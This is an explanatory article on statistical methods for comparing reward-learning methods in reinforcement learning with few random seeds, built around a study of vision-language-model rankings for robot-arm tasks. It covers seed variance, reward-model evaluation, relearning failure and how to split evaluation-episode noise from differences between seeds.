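# Comparing reward-learning methods by task success with few random seeds: matched seeds, paired t-tests and Holm correction

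## Reward learning, random seeds and the example study

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. There is no ready-made formula for the reward when a robot has to clean a table or scramble an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A robot trained with a rough substitute often scores well without doing what its designer wanted.

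Reward learning fits the formula to data instead. People, or more recently other AI systems, compare examples of behaviour, and a neural network called the learned reward model is trained to give higher numbers to the examples they prefer. A direct way to compare methods for fitting this model is to train a policy on each learned reward and count how often the policy completes the real task. Each training run takes a lot of computation and is partly random, so researchers often compare methods on three to ten runs each, which raises the question of how much so few runs can establish.

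### From preferences to a policy

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes in parallel. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices collected so far. As the policy's behaviour changes, the person compares new clips, and these choices update the reward model, which changes the policy's behaviour again.

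The fitting step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(a)$ for the number that the reward model gives to item $a$. The model then puts the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

With equal rewards, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices more probable. The formula uses only differences in reward, so two separately trained reward models need not share a common scale. This is one reason to compare methods by task success rather than by learned reward.

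Because human labellers are slow, *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text together. The program draws random pairs of camera images from the policy's stored attempts and sends them to the VLM with a short description of the goal. The VLM first writes an analysis of the two images, then answers either which one is closer to the goal or that there is no difference. The program drops pairs judged to have no difference. After each update of the reward model, the program rescores all stored experience with the new reward.

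A VLM can also rank several images in one query. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked for complete rankings of K images, with K = 3, 4 or 5, and compared two ways of learning from them. The Plackett-Luce model (PL) treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all K images, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three images in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, the probability of the ranking is

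$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)} + e^{r(c)}} \times \frac{e^{r(b)}}{e^{r(b)} + e^{r(c)}}.$$

The alternative, BT-Kwise, breaks the ranking into the pairs it implies ($a$ over $b$, $a$ over $c$, $b$ over $c$) and fits each pair with the Bradley-Terry formula, as if a labeller had judged it separately. Three images yield three pairs, four yield six and five yield ten. Both methods send the VLM the same kind of request the same number of times. They differ only in the fitting rule, and the two rules are identical when K = 2.

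Theory had not established which rule should do better. Katkuri and colleagues cite work by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao in which the full ranking is more statistically efficient, and work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting the ranking into pairs did better in practice.

### What a seed changes

A training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights of its networks, to choose the untrained policy's exploratory actions, and to select which stored images go to the VLM. These numbers come from a generator whose whole sequence is determined by one starting number, the seed. For each method, one training seed means one full training run and so one trained policy.

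Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, ran a clean demonstration. They trained a simulated drone to hover, five times with one seed and five times with five different seeds, and held everything else fixed. The same-seed runs produced identical policies, down to the last network weight, and a final score of 18.43 every time. The different seeds gave 18.08 ± 1.27. The first number is the mean, the sum of the scores divided by how many there are. The second is the standard deviation, a measure of how far single scores typically lie from the mean: square each score's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. (Exact repetition is not something to take for granted. Haridevan and colleagues had to build a simulator that advances in lockstep with the policy, because in the usual arrangement the timing of messages between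 programs adds randomness that no seed controls.)

Chance differences between seeds can grow because the policy produces its own training data. If the robot arm happens to bump a drawer open early in training, images of the open drawer enter the store, the VLM can rank them highly, and the reward model learns what progress looks like. If the arm never touches the drawer, the VLM has to rank near-identical images of a closed one. A side experiment by Katkuri and colleagues fits this explanation, though with three seeds it is only a hint. On a drawer-opening task with a single ranking of three images per round, seeds 0, 1 and 2 ended at 0%, 65% and 15% success when the program drew images at random. The same seeds reached 80%, 100% and 100% when it picked images from different stages of the task.

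The size of the spread depends on the algorithm and the task. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed while the others learned, so the scores formed two clusters and the mean was not typical of either. SAC, the algorithm that Katkuri and colleagues use, generally varied less but was also erratic on some tasks.

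Results on physical robots can also vary widely between seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares policies that imitate recorded examples on a low-cost arm. One recipe with 100 demonstrations scored 6 out of 10 with one seed and 0 out of 10 with another, which scored 0 again when re-tested.

With 200 demonstrations the order reversed, with the first seed's policy succeeding in 3 of 10 trials and the second's in 7. When the experimenters retested the second policy six days later, it succeeded in only 2. Ten trials evidently give a noisy measurement even of one fixed policy.

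*Why2Speak* (2026) is the most awkward case for anyone comparing rewards. It trained a model with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each. The outcome of interest, a "dependence gap", was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the first objective and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the second. The first objective's effect changes sign with the seed, and its three runs span 0.18, while the two objectives' means differ by less than 0.06 (both figures calculated from the published scores).

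The gaps are not always large, however. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found average variances in final success between 0.0025 and 0.0043 across four simulated environments, or standard deviations of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. Its methods learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, so a poor policy cannot degrade the data it learns from. That may be why they are steadier, although the variance figures alone cannot confirm it.

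### One algorithm against itself

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), the best-known warning about seeds, Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times to make a simulated two-legged figure run, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test, which compares the difference between means with the scatter of the scores, found the difference statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

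A test of this kind starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no true difference. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers often call a result significant when p is below 0.05. When there is no true difference, a significant result is a false positive, and a sound test with this threshold produces one about once in 20 tries. Here the null hypothesis was true because both groups came from the same code.

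This well-known example shows that a misleading split can happen, but not how often. Henderson and colleagues averaged the test over the whole training curve instead of applying it to the final scores. The printed t-value and p-value do not come from the same test, because a t of −9.09 on ten runs would give a p-value near 0.00002 (calculated from the standard formula). Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper shows one of them. With a threshold of 0.05, roughly six of those splits should look significant by chance alone.

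In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) first compared two algorithms with five seeds each and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), then disclosed that both were the same program. Next, they repeatedly drew pairs of groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted the false positives. With five seeds per group, a t-test that allows for unequal variances gave false positives somewhat more often than the nominal 5%, and a popular alternative based on resampling the scores gave them about 10% of the time. The t-test was therefore slightly too lenient but still usable. A greater danger came from common practices that Henderson and colleagues had found in published work, such as averaging fewer than five runs or reporting only the best few.

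### The example study

The comparison of PL with BT-Kwise by Katkuri and colleagues is a preprint submitted to the IEEE. It is useful as a worked example because its appendix lists the final score of every seed in the main comparison, so readers can redo the statistics.

The tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-World+*). Katkuri and colleagues chose three whose completion is easy to see in a picture: pulling a drawer open, pushing a door shut and pressing a button. They report that finding workable tasks took several trials and camera settings because the VLMs they tested struggled with more complex scenes. The three tasks are therefore not a random sample of the 50.

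Each training run lasts 100,000 environment steps, in 200 rounds of 500. For the first 18 rounds, the arm only explores and is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. In each of the remaining 182 rounds, the program sends four groups of images to the VLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and updates the reward model and then the policy. At the final checkpoint, the policy attempts the task in 20 deterministic evaluation episodes, with no further learning. Each episode counts as a success if it meets Meta-World's own criterion, and the seed's score is the percentage of successes.

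Every method ran on seeds 0 to 4. Besides PL and BT-Kwise at each K, the study includes BT-Pairwise and RL-VLM-F, which both learn from pairs of images. BT-Pairwise queries the VLM once per pair, and RL-VLM-F queries it twice. Three tasks, nine methods and five seeds give 135 training runs. The table gives the mean success rate in percent, with its standard error.

| Method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
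|---|---|---|---|
| PL, K = 3 | 74 ± 10.7 | 40 ± 16.4 | 22 ± 5.6 |
| PL, K = 4 | 86 ± 3.7 | 48 ± 19.3 | 41 ± 18.4 |
| PL, K = 5 | 81 ± 10.2 | 54 ± 13.2 | 26 ± 6.2 |
| BT-Kwise, K = 3 | 83 ± 3.4 | 44 ± 18.7 | 36 ± 13.2 |
| BT-Kwise, K = 4 | 84 ± 9.1 | 52 ± 16.0 | 45 ± 8.2 |
| BT-Kwise, K = 5 | 89 ± 7.1 | 47 ± 22.0 | 7 ± 4.4 |
| BT-Pairwise | 89 ± 5.1 | 39 ± 20.5 | 38 ± 15.9 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 4.9 | 39 ± 16.2 | 28 ± 12.3 |
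| Oracle | 86 ± 10.4 | 100 ± 0.0 | 88 ± 8.0 |

Katkuri and colleagues do not define "Oracle", which most likely means the same learning algorithm trained on the environment's own reward. Even this baseline had one bad seed on Drawer Open, where it scored 100, 90, 95, 100 and 45, so a learned reward is not the only source of the spread between seeds.

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds. It estimates how far the mean would typically fall from its true value if someone repeated the whole experiment with five new seeds. Tanaka and Mahmood warn against reading it as a measure of how much single runs differ, because it shrinks as seeds are added while the spread of the runs stays about the same. For PL at K = 4 on Door Close, the five scores are 50, 10, 100, 80 and 0, which give a standard deviation of about 43 points and a standard error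 of 19.3 points.

To isolate the effect of the fitting rule, the evaluation protocol compares PL with BT-Kwise on each task at each K, nine comparisons in all. BT-Kwise has the higher mean in six of them and PL in three. The widest gap, 19 points in favour of PL, is on Button Press at K = 5, and it rests on these ten scores:

| Button Press, K = 5 | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
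|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL | 15 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 26 |
| BT-Kwise | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 7 |

The standard deviations calculated from these scores are 13.9 points for PL and 9.7 for BT-Kwise. This comparison is the only one of the nine with a p-value below 0.05, and it is no longer significant once Katkuri and colleagues correct for the other eight. Both methods also do poorly on this task. PL's best seed pressed the button in 9 of 20 attempts, and three of the five BT-Kwise policies never pressed it.

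## Choosing ground-truth success as the outcome

A researcher can evaluate a learned reward model by inspecting the rewards it assigns, or by training a policy on it and observing what the policy does. Katkuri and colleagues trained policies and measured ground-truth success, the environment's own yes-or-no test of the task, which is withheld from both the reward model and the policy during training. This requires a full training run for every data point, but measures that need less compute can be poor predictors of what a policy will learn.

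### Scores that need no policy

The easiest measure to compute is agreement with held-out preferences. Researchers set aside some labelled comparisons, fit the reward model to the rest, and count how often it scores the labeller's preferred item higher. A finer measure, the log-likelihood, averages the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to each recorded choice. A reward model that puts 90% on the labeller's choice scores −0.11 for that pair, compared with −0.51 at 60% and −2.30 at 10%, so confident mistakes lower the average most.

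Agreement with held-out labels is misleading where the labeller is wrong. If a VLM misjudges how far a door is open, a reward model trained on its labels can repeat the mistake on the held-out pairs and still score well. Agreement also depends on which pairs are tested. A wide-open drawer is easy to tell from a shut one, so a reward model can score well on a test set full of such pairs and still misjudge the small differences that must guide an untrained policy. Katkuri and colleagues held out 20% of their preference labels when fitting each reward model, so their runs presumably produced agreement figures, but the paper does not report any.

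In a simulator the true reward is usually available as a formula, and researchers can measure how far a learned reward lies from it. Simple subtraction will not do, because two rewards can differ everywhere and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does potential shaping, which replaces the reward $r$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ with

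$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below one that makes later rewards count slightly less. When the policy leaves a state, it loses any bonus it gained on entering, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2021) proposes EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences in shaping and scale. EPIC converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping, rescales the two rewards to a common size, and takes the root-mean-square difference between them over a chosen collection of moves, called the coverage distribution. The result depends on that collection because a reward can be accurate on the moves of a skilled policy and very inaccurate on those of an unskilled one.

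A larger EPIC distance from the true reward also does not always produce a worse policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, learned rewards for a 10 × 10 grid where an agent must walk from one corner to another. After 400,000 training steps, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew, but new policies trained on the learned rewards did not get noticeably worse. Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that EPIC needs reward values for moves that may be physically impossible, for which a learned reward has had no training data. Their alternative uses an approximate model of the environment to keep the comparison close to moves that can occur.

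### Return and success

A trained policy is usually scored by its return under the true reward, which is the sum of the rewards it collects in an episode. For some tasks, there is little else to measure. McKinney and colleagues also used HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. This task has no finish line or other criterion for success.

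Return can mislead on tasks with an end point, such as opening a drawer. Designers often add partial credit to the reward so that the policy has something to learn from before it first succeeds. For example, a drawer task might give 2 points per step for approaching the handle, 4 for holding it and 10 once the drawer is open. A policy that grips the handle at once and never pulls gets 2,000 points in 500 steps. One that approaches slowly for 450 steps and then opens the drawer gets 900 + 500 = 1,400. These numbers are invented, but any reward with generous partial credit can give a failing policy a higher return than a successful one.

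Measuring success avoids this problem but discards information. A door left a finger's width open counts the same as one the arm never touched. A yes-or-no outcome also cannot distinguish between methods when a task is too easy or too hard. Before the main study, Katkuri and colleagues ran PL and BT-Kwise once each on CartPole, a simple balancing task, and both reached 100% success. When they tried a smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on a Meta-World reaching task, no policy succeeded.

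### When accurate rewards train poor policies

The strongest argument for training a policy before judging a reward comes from language models, where researchers have compared many reward models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how a reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but training speed also depends on the gaps between the rewards of outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues measure those gaps by the reward variance, the average squared distance of the reward from its mean over the policy's own outputs.

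In the drawer task, a reward could run from 0 for a shut drawer to 1 for a fully open one, but stay below 0.001 until the drawer is halfway out. This reward ranks every pair of images correctly, but an arm that has only nudged the drawer receives almost the same reward whatever it does, so it gets almost no indication of which actions to repeat. Rescaling the reward to a standard range does not help, because states that the arm never reaches take up nearly all the range.

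Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3},$$

with the variance taken at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. A second theorem, for a simplified kind of policy, pairs a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches arbitrarily slowly with an almost completely inaccurate one that teaches fast. The inaccurate one works because it gives a much higher reward to one good output than to everything else.

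In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to ArmoRM's rankings, using different mixtures of training pairs, and built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. On pairs of the policy's own outputs, the five fitted models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs correctly, and the sixth ranked all of them correctly. The sixth model's reward variance was 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Over three runs per reward model, it raised the true reward markedly more slowly than less accurate models did.

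After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) The negative figure deserves little weight because it rests on six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but unhelpful, and Razin and colleagues note that the relation can change with the set of models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because a policy that keeps optimising an inaccurate reward eventually stops improving on the true reward and can get worse.

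In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with reward models that were not designed to fail. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, then averaged its scores on nine tasks. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. They also tested best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. The two downstream columns below use different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

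| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on a Tulu model, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

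The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but training with them barely moved the policy from its starting point. Training with a Tulu-based reward model that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark raised the same policy to 60.2. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to lineage, because a reward model works better in PPO when it starts from the same branch as the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but went through different further training. Very poor accuracy still did damage, as the last row shows, but within the first row a gap of almost 19 benchmark points made no visible difference after PPO.

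Both studies concern language models and policy gradient methods. SAC, the algorithm in the running example, learns differently, so neither the theorem nor the lineage effect carries over directly. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) studied tasks closer to the robot case. They compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, which a program can use to choose the next comparison to request. The 12 tasks included simulated running, maze navigation and twirling a pen with a robot hand. For each of 12 seeds, each method received 60 comparisons per task, with simulated labels based on the true reward.

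Their own method, PreferenceEKF, gave the best log-likelihood on held-out comparisons in most tasks. They then used the learned rewards to train policies from fixed recordings, with five seeds. The better predictions did not visibly improve behaviour. On average across the tasks, the policies from all five methods converged to similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward.

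This result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the study measured return rather than success and used only five seeds, which can easily miss a moderate difference. The training algorithm also learns only from recorded actions, so a mediocre reward may do less harm than it would to a robot that has to explore. Still, the study is a fair warning that a method that predicts preferences better may not produce better policies, so claims about policy quality need to be based on trained policies.

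### What a success rate mixes together

A success rate depends on everything that produced the policy: the labeller, the choice of images, the fitting rule, the learning algorithm, the exploration and the length of training. A low rate therefore does not show which of these failed. On Drawer Open, Katkuri and colleagues found that PL with three images per ranking averaged 74% success when the VLM supplied four rankings per round and 49% when it supplied one, even though the fitting rule was the same.

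An oracle baseline narrows the possible causes of low success because it changes only the reward. On Door Close, the oracle reached 100% on every seed, while the eight learned-reward methods averaged between 39% and 54%. SAC can evidently master this task within 100,000 steps when the reward is good, so the shortfall must come from the learned rewards and the exploration they encourage. Button Press shows a similar gap, with 88% for the oracle and between 7% and 45% for the others. Both tasks leave ample room for a better reward-learning method to improve on these results.

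On Drawer Open, the oracle averaged 86%, and three learned-reward methods did better: RL-VLM-F with 92%, and BT-Pairwise and BT-Kwise at K = 5 with 89% each. It would be surprising if rewards fitted to a VLM's labels really were better than the environment's own, and chance is enough to explain the result. The largest gap, 6 points, is well below the oracle's standard error of 10.4. Without its one bad seed, the oracle would have averaged 96% (calculated from the published scores). Dropping that seed after seeing its score would not solve the problem, because the learned-reward methods had bad seeds too.

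A learned reward may also be better to train on than the environment's reward, which is not the same thing as success. If the environment's reward gives partial credit, a policy can collect plenty of it without finishing the task. Even a correct reward may not be the quickest to learn from. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on some of the fitted reward models raised the true reward faster in the first two passes through the data than training on the true reward. Something similar could happen on Drawer Open, though five seeds cannot distinguish it from luck. Either way, the oracle is a reference point, and a learned reward can score above it. Katkuri and colleagues write in their abstract that the best PL configuration "matches the Oracle baseline" on this task, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline's average includes a failed run.

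To isolate the effect of one component, a study has to hold the others fixed, as the comparison of PL with BT-Kwise at the same K does. PL and RL-VLM-F differ in the number of images per query, the prompts and the number of VLM calls (728 per run for PL and 1,456 for RL-VLM-F), so a gap in success between them could come from any of these. Even the result of comparing PL with BT-Kwise holds only for the setting tested. A fitting rule that does better with SAC after 100,000 steps might do no better with another algorithm or a longer run.

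### Relearning failure

Success is also a limited measure of the reward model when it and the policy learn together, as in the running example. At each stage the reward model only has to guide the policy from where it currently is, so the policy may end up performing well even though the final reward model could not train a new policy from scratch. McKinney and colleagues call this a relearning failure. They call the policy trained alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new policy trained afterwards on the finished reward model the relearner.

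McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment varied how long the sampler trained between requests for labels. The number of comparisons stayed at 2,000, collected over 50 rounds, while the sampler's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, for a total of 50 relearners. Relearners did worse as sampler training increased, even though the samplers improved, so choosing a setting by sampler performance alone would have selected the one that produced the least reusable rewards.

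McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the comparisons cause this. A sampler that trains for a long time between rounds soon runs well, so most of the clips it supplies for labelling show good running. The reward model then has few examples of how bad running turns into good running, which a new policy needs first. The spread of clips in example runs from the two extreme settings supports this explanation. The theory of Razin and colleagues suggests another possible cause, which is that the finished reward is nearly constant across the behaviour of an untrained policy.

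A second experiment shows a different mechanism in a 20 × 20 grid split in two by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. Samplers spend most of their time there, so the reward model sees few comparisons from the outer half, and the rewards it assigns there are largely arbitrary. Sometimes the model gives its highest reward to a state in the outer half, and a relearner goes there. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks evened out the arbitrary values, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The averaging had almost no effect on the samplers, so its benefit would not have shown up in the usual evaluation.

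McKinney and colleagues call for a retraining test to detect such failures. The researcher freezes the reward model, trains a new policy on it from random weights, and scores that policy by the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues had done this for Atari games in 2018, but reported it only briefly. Both of McKinney and colleagues' settings have simple tasks and true rewards, and they say the remedies that worked there may not work at a larger scale.

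Some later studies routinely retrain. Zhou and Biyik finish their reward models before training any policy on them. Razin and colleagues and Malik and colleagues also use frozen reward models, although their policies start from an already competent language model. The results for Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* resemble a relearning failure in one respect, because whether a reward model worked well for training depended on which policy was being trained.

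The success rates that Katkuri and colleagues report are for the policies that collected the images during reward learning. They support claims about the policies that PL and BT-Kwise produce, but not about whether either rule yields a reward that could train a new policy. The rewards may be somewhat more reusable because the program samples evenly from an image store large enough to hold the entire run, so clumsy early behaviour keeps appearing in the rankings. Training a new policy on each of the 120 learned rewards would settle the question, and would take 120 more training runs but no further VLM queries.

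If the user only wants a working policy for one environment, relearning failure does no harm, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that a method that fails at relearning learns a policy from preferences and should not count as learning a reward.

### Fixing the definition of success

Defining success as "the arm completed the task" still leaves several decisions open, including when to check for completion. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, and a study can count it as a success if the arm passes the test at any step or only if it passes at the last one. For Drawer Open the two rules should usually agree, since a drawer tends to stay where the arm leaves it. But if a button springs back, a policy that presses it once and lets go succeeds only under the first rule. Katkuri and colleagues use Meta-World's own criterion but do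 not specify which rule they applied. Their comparison of PL with BT-Kwise is fair as long as they used the same rule for both methods, but their percentages may not be comparable with those from another study.

The definition of success should also match what the reward model learned. For Door Close, the VLM is prompted to prefer images with a smaller opening, but the simulator counts the door as shut only once it passes a cut-off. A policy can follow the prompt and still stop just short of the cut-off on every attempt. If many failures are near misses like this, a success rate of 40% understates how much the policy learned from the reward model. Reporting the final door angle alongside success would show how common they are.

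Researchers must also decide what the success signal may influence. Katkuri and colleagues kept the true reward out of training for all the learned-reward methods, but their own choices could still let it affect the results. For example, their search for workable tasks kept those where the approach already succeeded at least sometimes, though this need not favour PL over BT-Kwise. Malik and colleagues use the outcome to select the best intermediate version of each policy, which makes every reported score somewhat optimistic. Katkuri and colleagues avoid this by scoring the policy at the end of training.

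Sometimes the training labels come from the success signal itself. Zhou and Biyik also tested their method on recordings of real robots, where the available feedback was whether each attempt succeeded or failed. Success on new attempts is still a useful test of a reward model trained on these labels, but the study no longer measures whether preferences alone can replace a success signal.

The last decision is which starting positions and goals to use. A policy that opens a drawer from one fixed position may have memorised a single movement. Katkuri and colleagues do not describe the range of positions in their 20 evaluation episodes. However, their policies are deterministic at evaluation. If the simulator is deterministic too, 20 attempts from the same position would all end the same way, and every seed would score either 0% or 100%. Most of the published scores lie in between, so the positions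 must have varied. We don't know how widely they varied, and the same success rate would be more impressive over a wider range.

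## Turning evaluation episodes into one score per seed

Once a study has fixed what counts as success and where episodes start, each trained policy attempts the task $m$ times. If the policy from training seed $i$ succeeds $X_i$ times, its score is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{m}.$$

Katkuri and colleagues use 20 episodes, so every score is a multiple of 5%. Each training run gives one score, however many episodes went into it. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) likewise treat an algorithm's final performance as a random quantity and each run with a new seed as one draw from it, so the sample size is the number of seeds.

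The score $\hat p_i$ estimates $p_i$, the success rate that the same policy would reach over an unlimited number of episodes. Scores differ between seeds both because the policies differ and because 20 episodes measure each policy imprecisely. It matters which source of variation is larger, because longer evaluation reduces only the imprecision.

### Differences between policies and noise from episodes

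Suppose a fixed policy succeeds from exactly half of all starting positions. If each episode starts from a randomly drawn position, the variance of the policy's score is $p(1-p)/m$. With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 20$, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, and about one evaluation in 25 would give a score below 30% or above 70%. The standard deviation shrinks as the true success rate moves away from 50%, falling to 6.7 points at 90% and to zero at 0% or 100%.

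Across seeds, $p$ itself varies. Write $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ for the variance of the true success rates between training seeds. The variance of the observed scores is then the sum of two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{m},$$

where $E$ stands for the average over training seeds. The standard error of a method's mean over $n$ seeds is the square root of this sum divided by $n$. Running more seeds shrinks both parts, while running more episodes shrinks only the second.

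The seed-by-seed scores are enough to estimate both parts. Averaging $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(m-1)$ over the seeds estimates the episode noise. Dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ corrects for $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ being slightly too small on average. Subtracting the episode noise from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$.

On Door Close with K = 5, the five BT-Kwise policies had success rates of 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0%. The variance of these rates is 2,420 squared percentage points. Three of the policies always or never succeeded, so they contribute zero to the estimate of episode noise. The other two have $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ values of 0.09 and 0.1875. The average over all five seeds is 0.0555, and dividing it by 19 gives an episode-noise variance of 0.0029, or 29 squared percentage points. Episode noise accounts for about 1% of the variance between seeds.

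The next table repeats the calculation for three other sets of scores from the study. The last three columns give the standard error of the mean in percentage points, first as published and then as it would be with more episodes or more seeds, if the estimated variances are right.

| Scores | Variance | Episode noise | 5 seeds, 20 episodes | 5 seeds, 100 episodes | 10 seeds, 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
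| Door Close, BT-Kwise, K = 5 | 2,420 | 29 (1%) | 22.0 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| Button Press, PL, K = 5 | 193 | 93 (48%) | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Button Press, BT-Kwise, K = 5 | 95 | 30 (32%) | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Drawer Open, PL, K = 4 | 68 | 61 (90%) | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

On Door Close, evaluating each policy for five times as many episodes would leave the standard error almost unchanged, but doubling the number of seeds would cut it by 30%. On Drawer Open, more episodes would help more than more seeds. Katkuri and colleagues describe K = 4 as the most consistent PL setting on that task, with scores of 85, 85, 80, 80 and 100. The standard deviation of these scores is 8.2 points, and a single policy with a true success rate of 86% would show nearly as much spread (7.8 points) over five evaluations of 20 random starts each. The five policies may be almost equally good, and more episodes would help show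 whether they are.

These shares are rough, because a variance computed from five scores is very uncertain. For BT-Kwise with K = 3 on Drawer Open, the estimated episode noise is larger than the estimated total variance (72 against 58), although the true episode noise cannot exceed the true total variance. The policies probably differ too little for the difference to be detected with 20 episodes.

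A larger robot study confirms that running many evaluation episodes per seed cannot make up for having few seeds. In *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained robot policies on recordings of people and tested them on 20 Meta-World tasks, with 144 starting positions per task. That makes 2,880 episodes per training seed, which brings the episode noise below one percentage point. Yet one recipe, which used 5,000 randomly chosen recordings, averaged 58.8%, 55.4% and 46.8% success with its three training seeds.

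Cost matters too. Going from 20 to 100 episodes for five Button Press policies takes at most 200,000 extra simulator steps, with no learning and no queries to the VLM. Five more training runs take 500,000 steps, 3,640 VLM queries and all the updates to the reward model and the policy. If training one seed costs as much as $C$ evaluation episodes, the number of episodes that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

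$$m^* = \sqrt{C \times \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}}.$$

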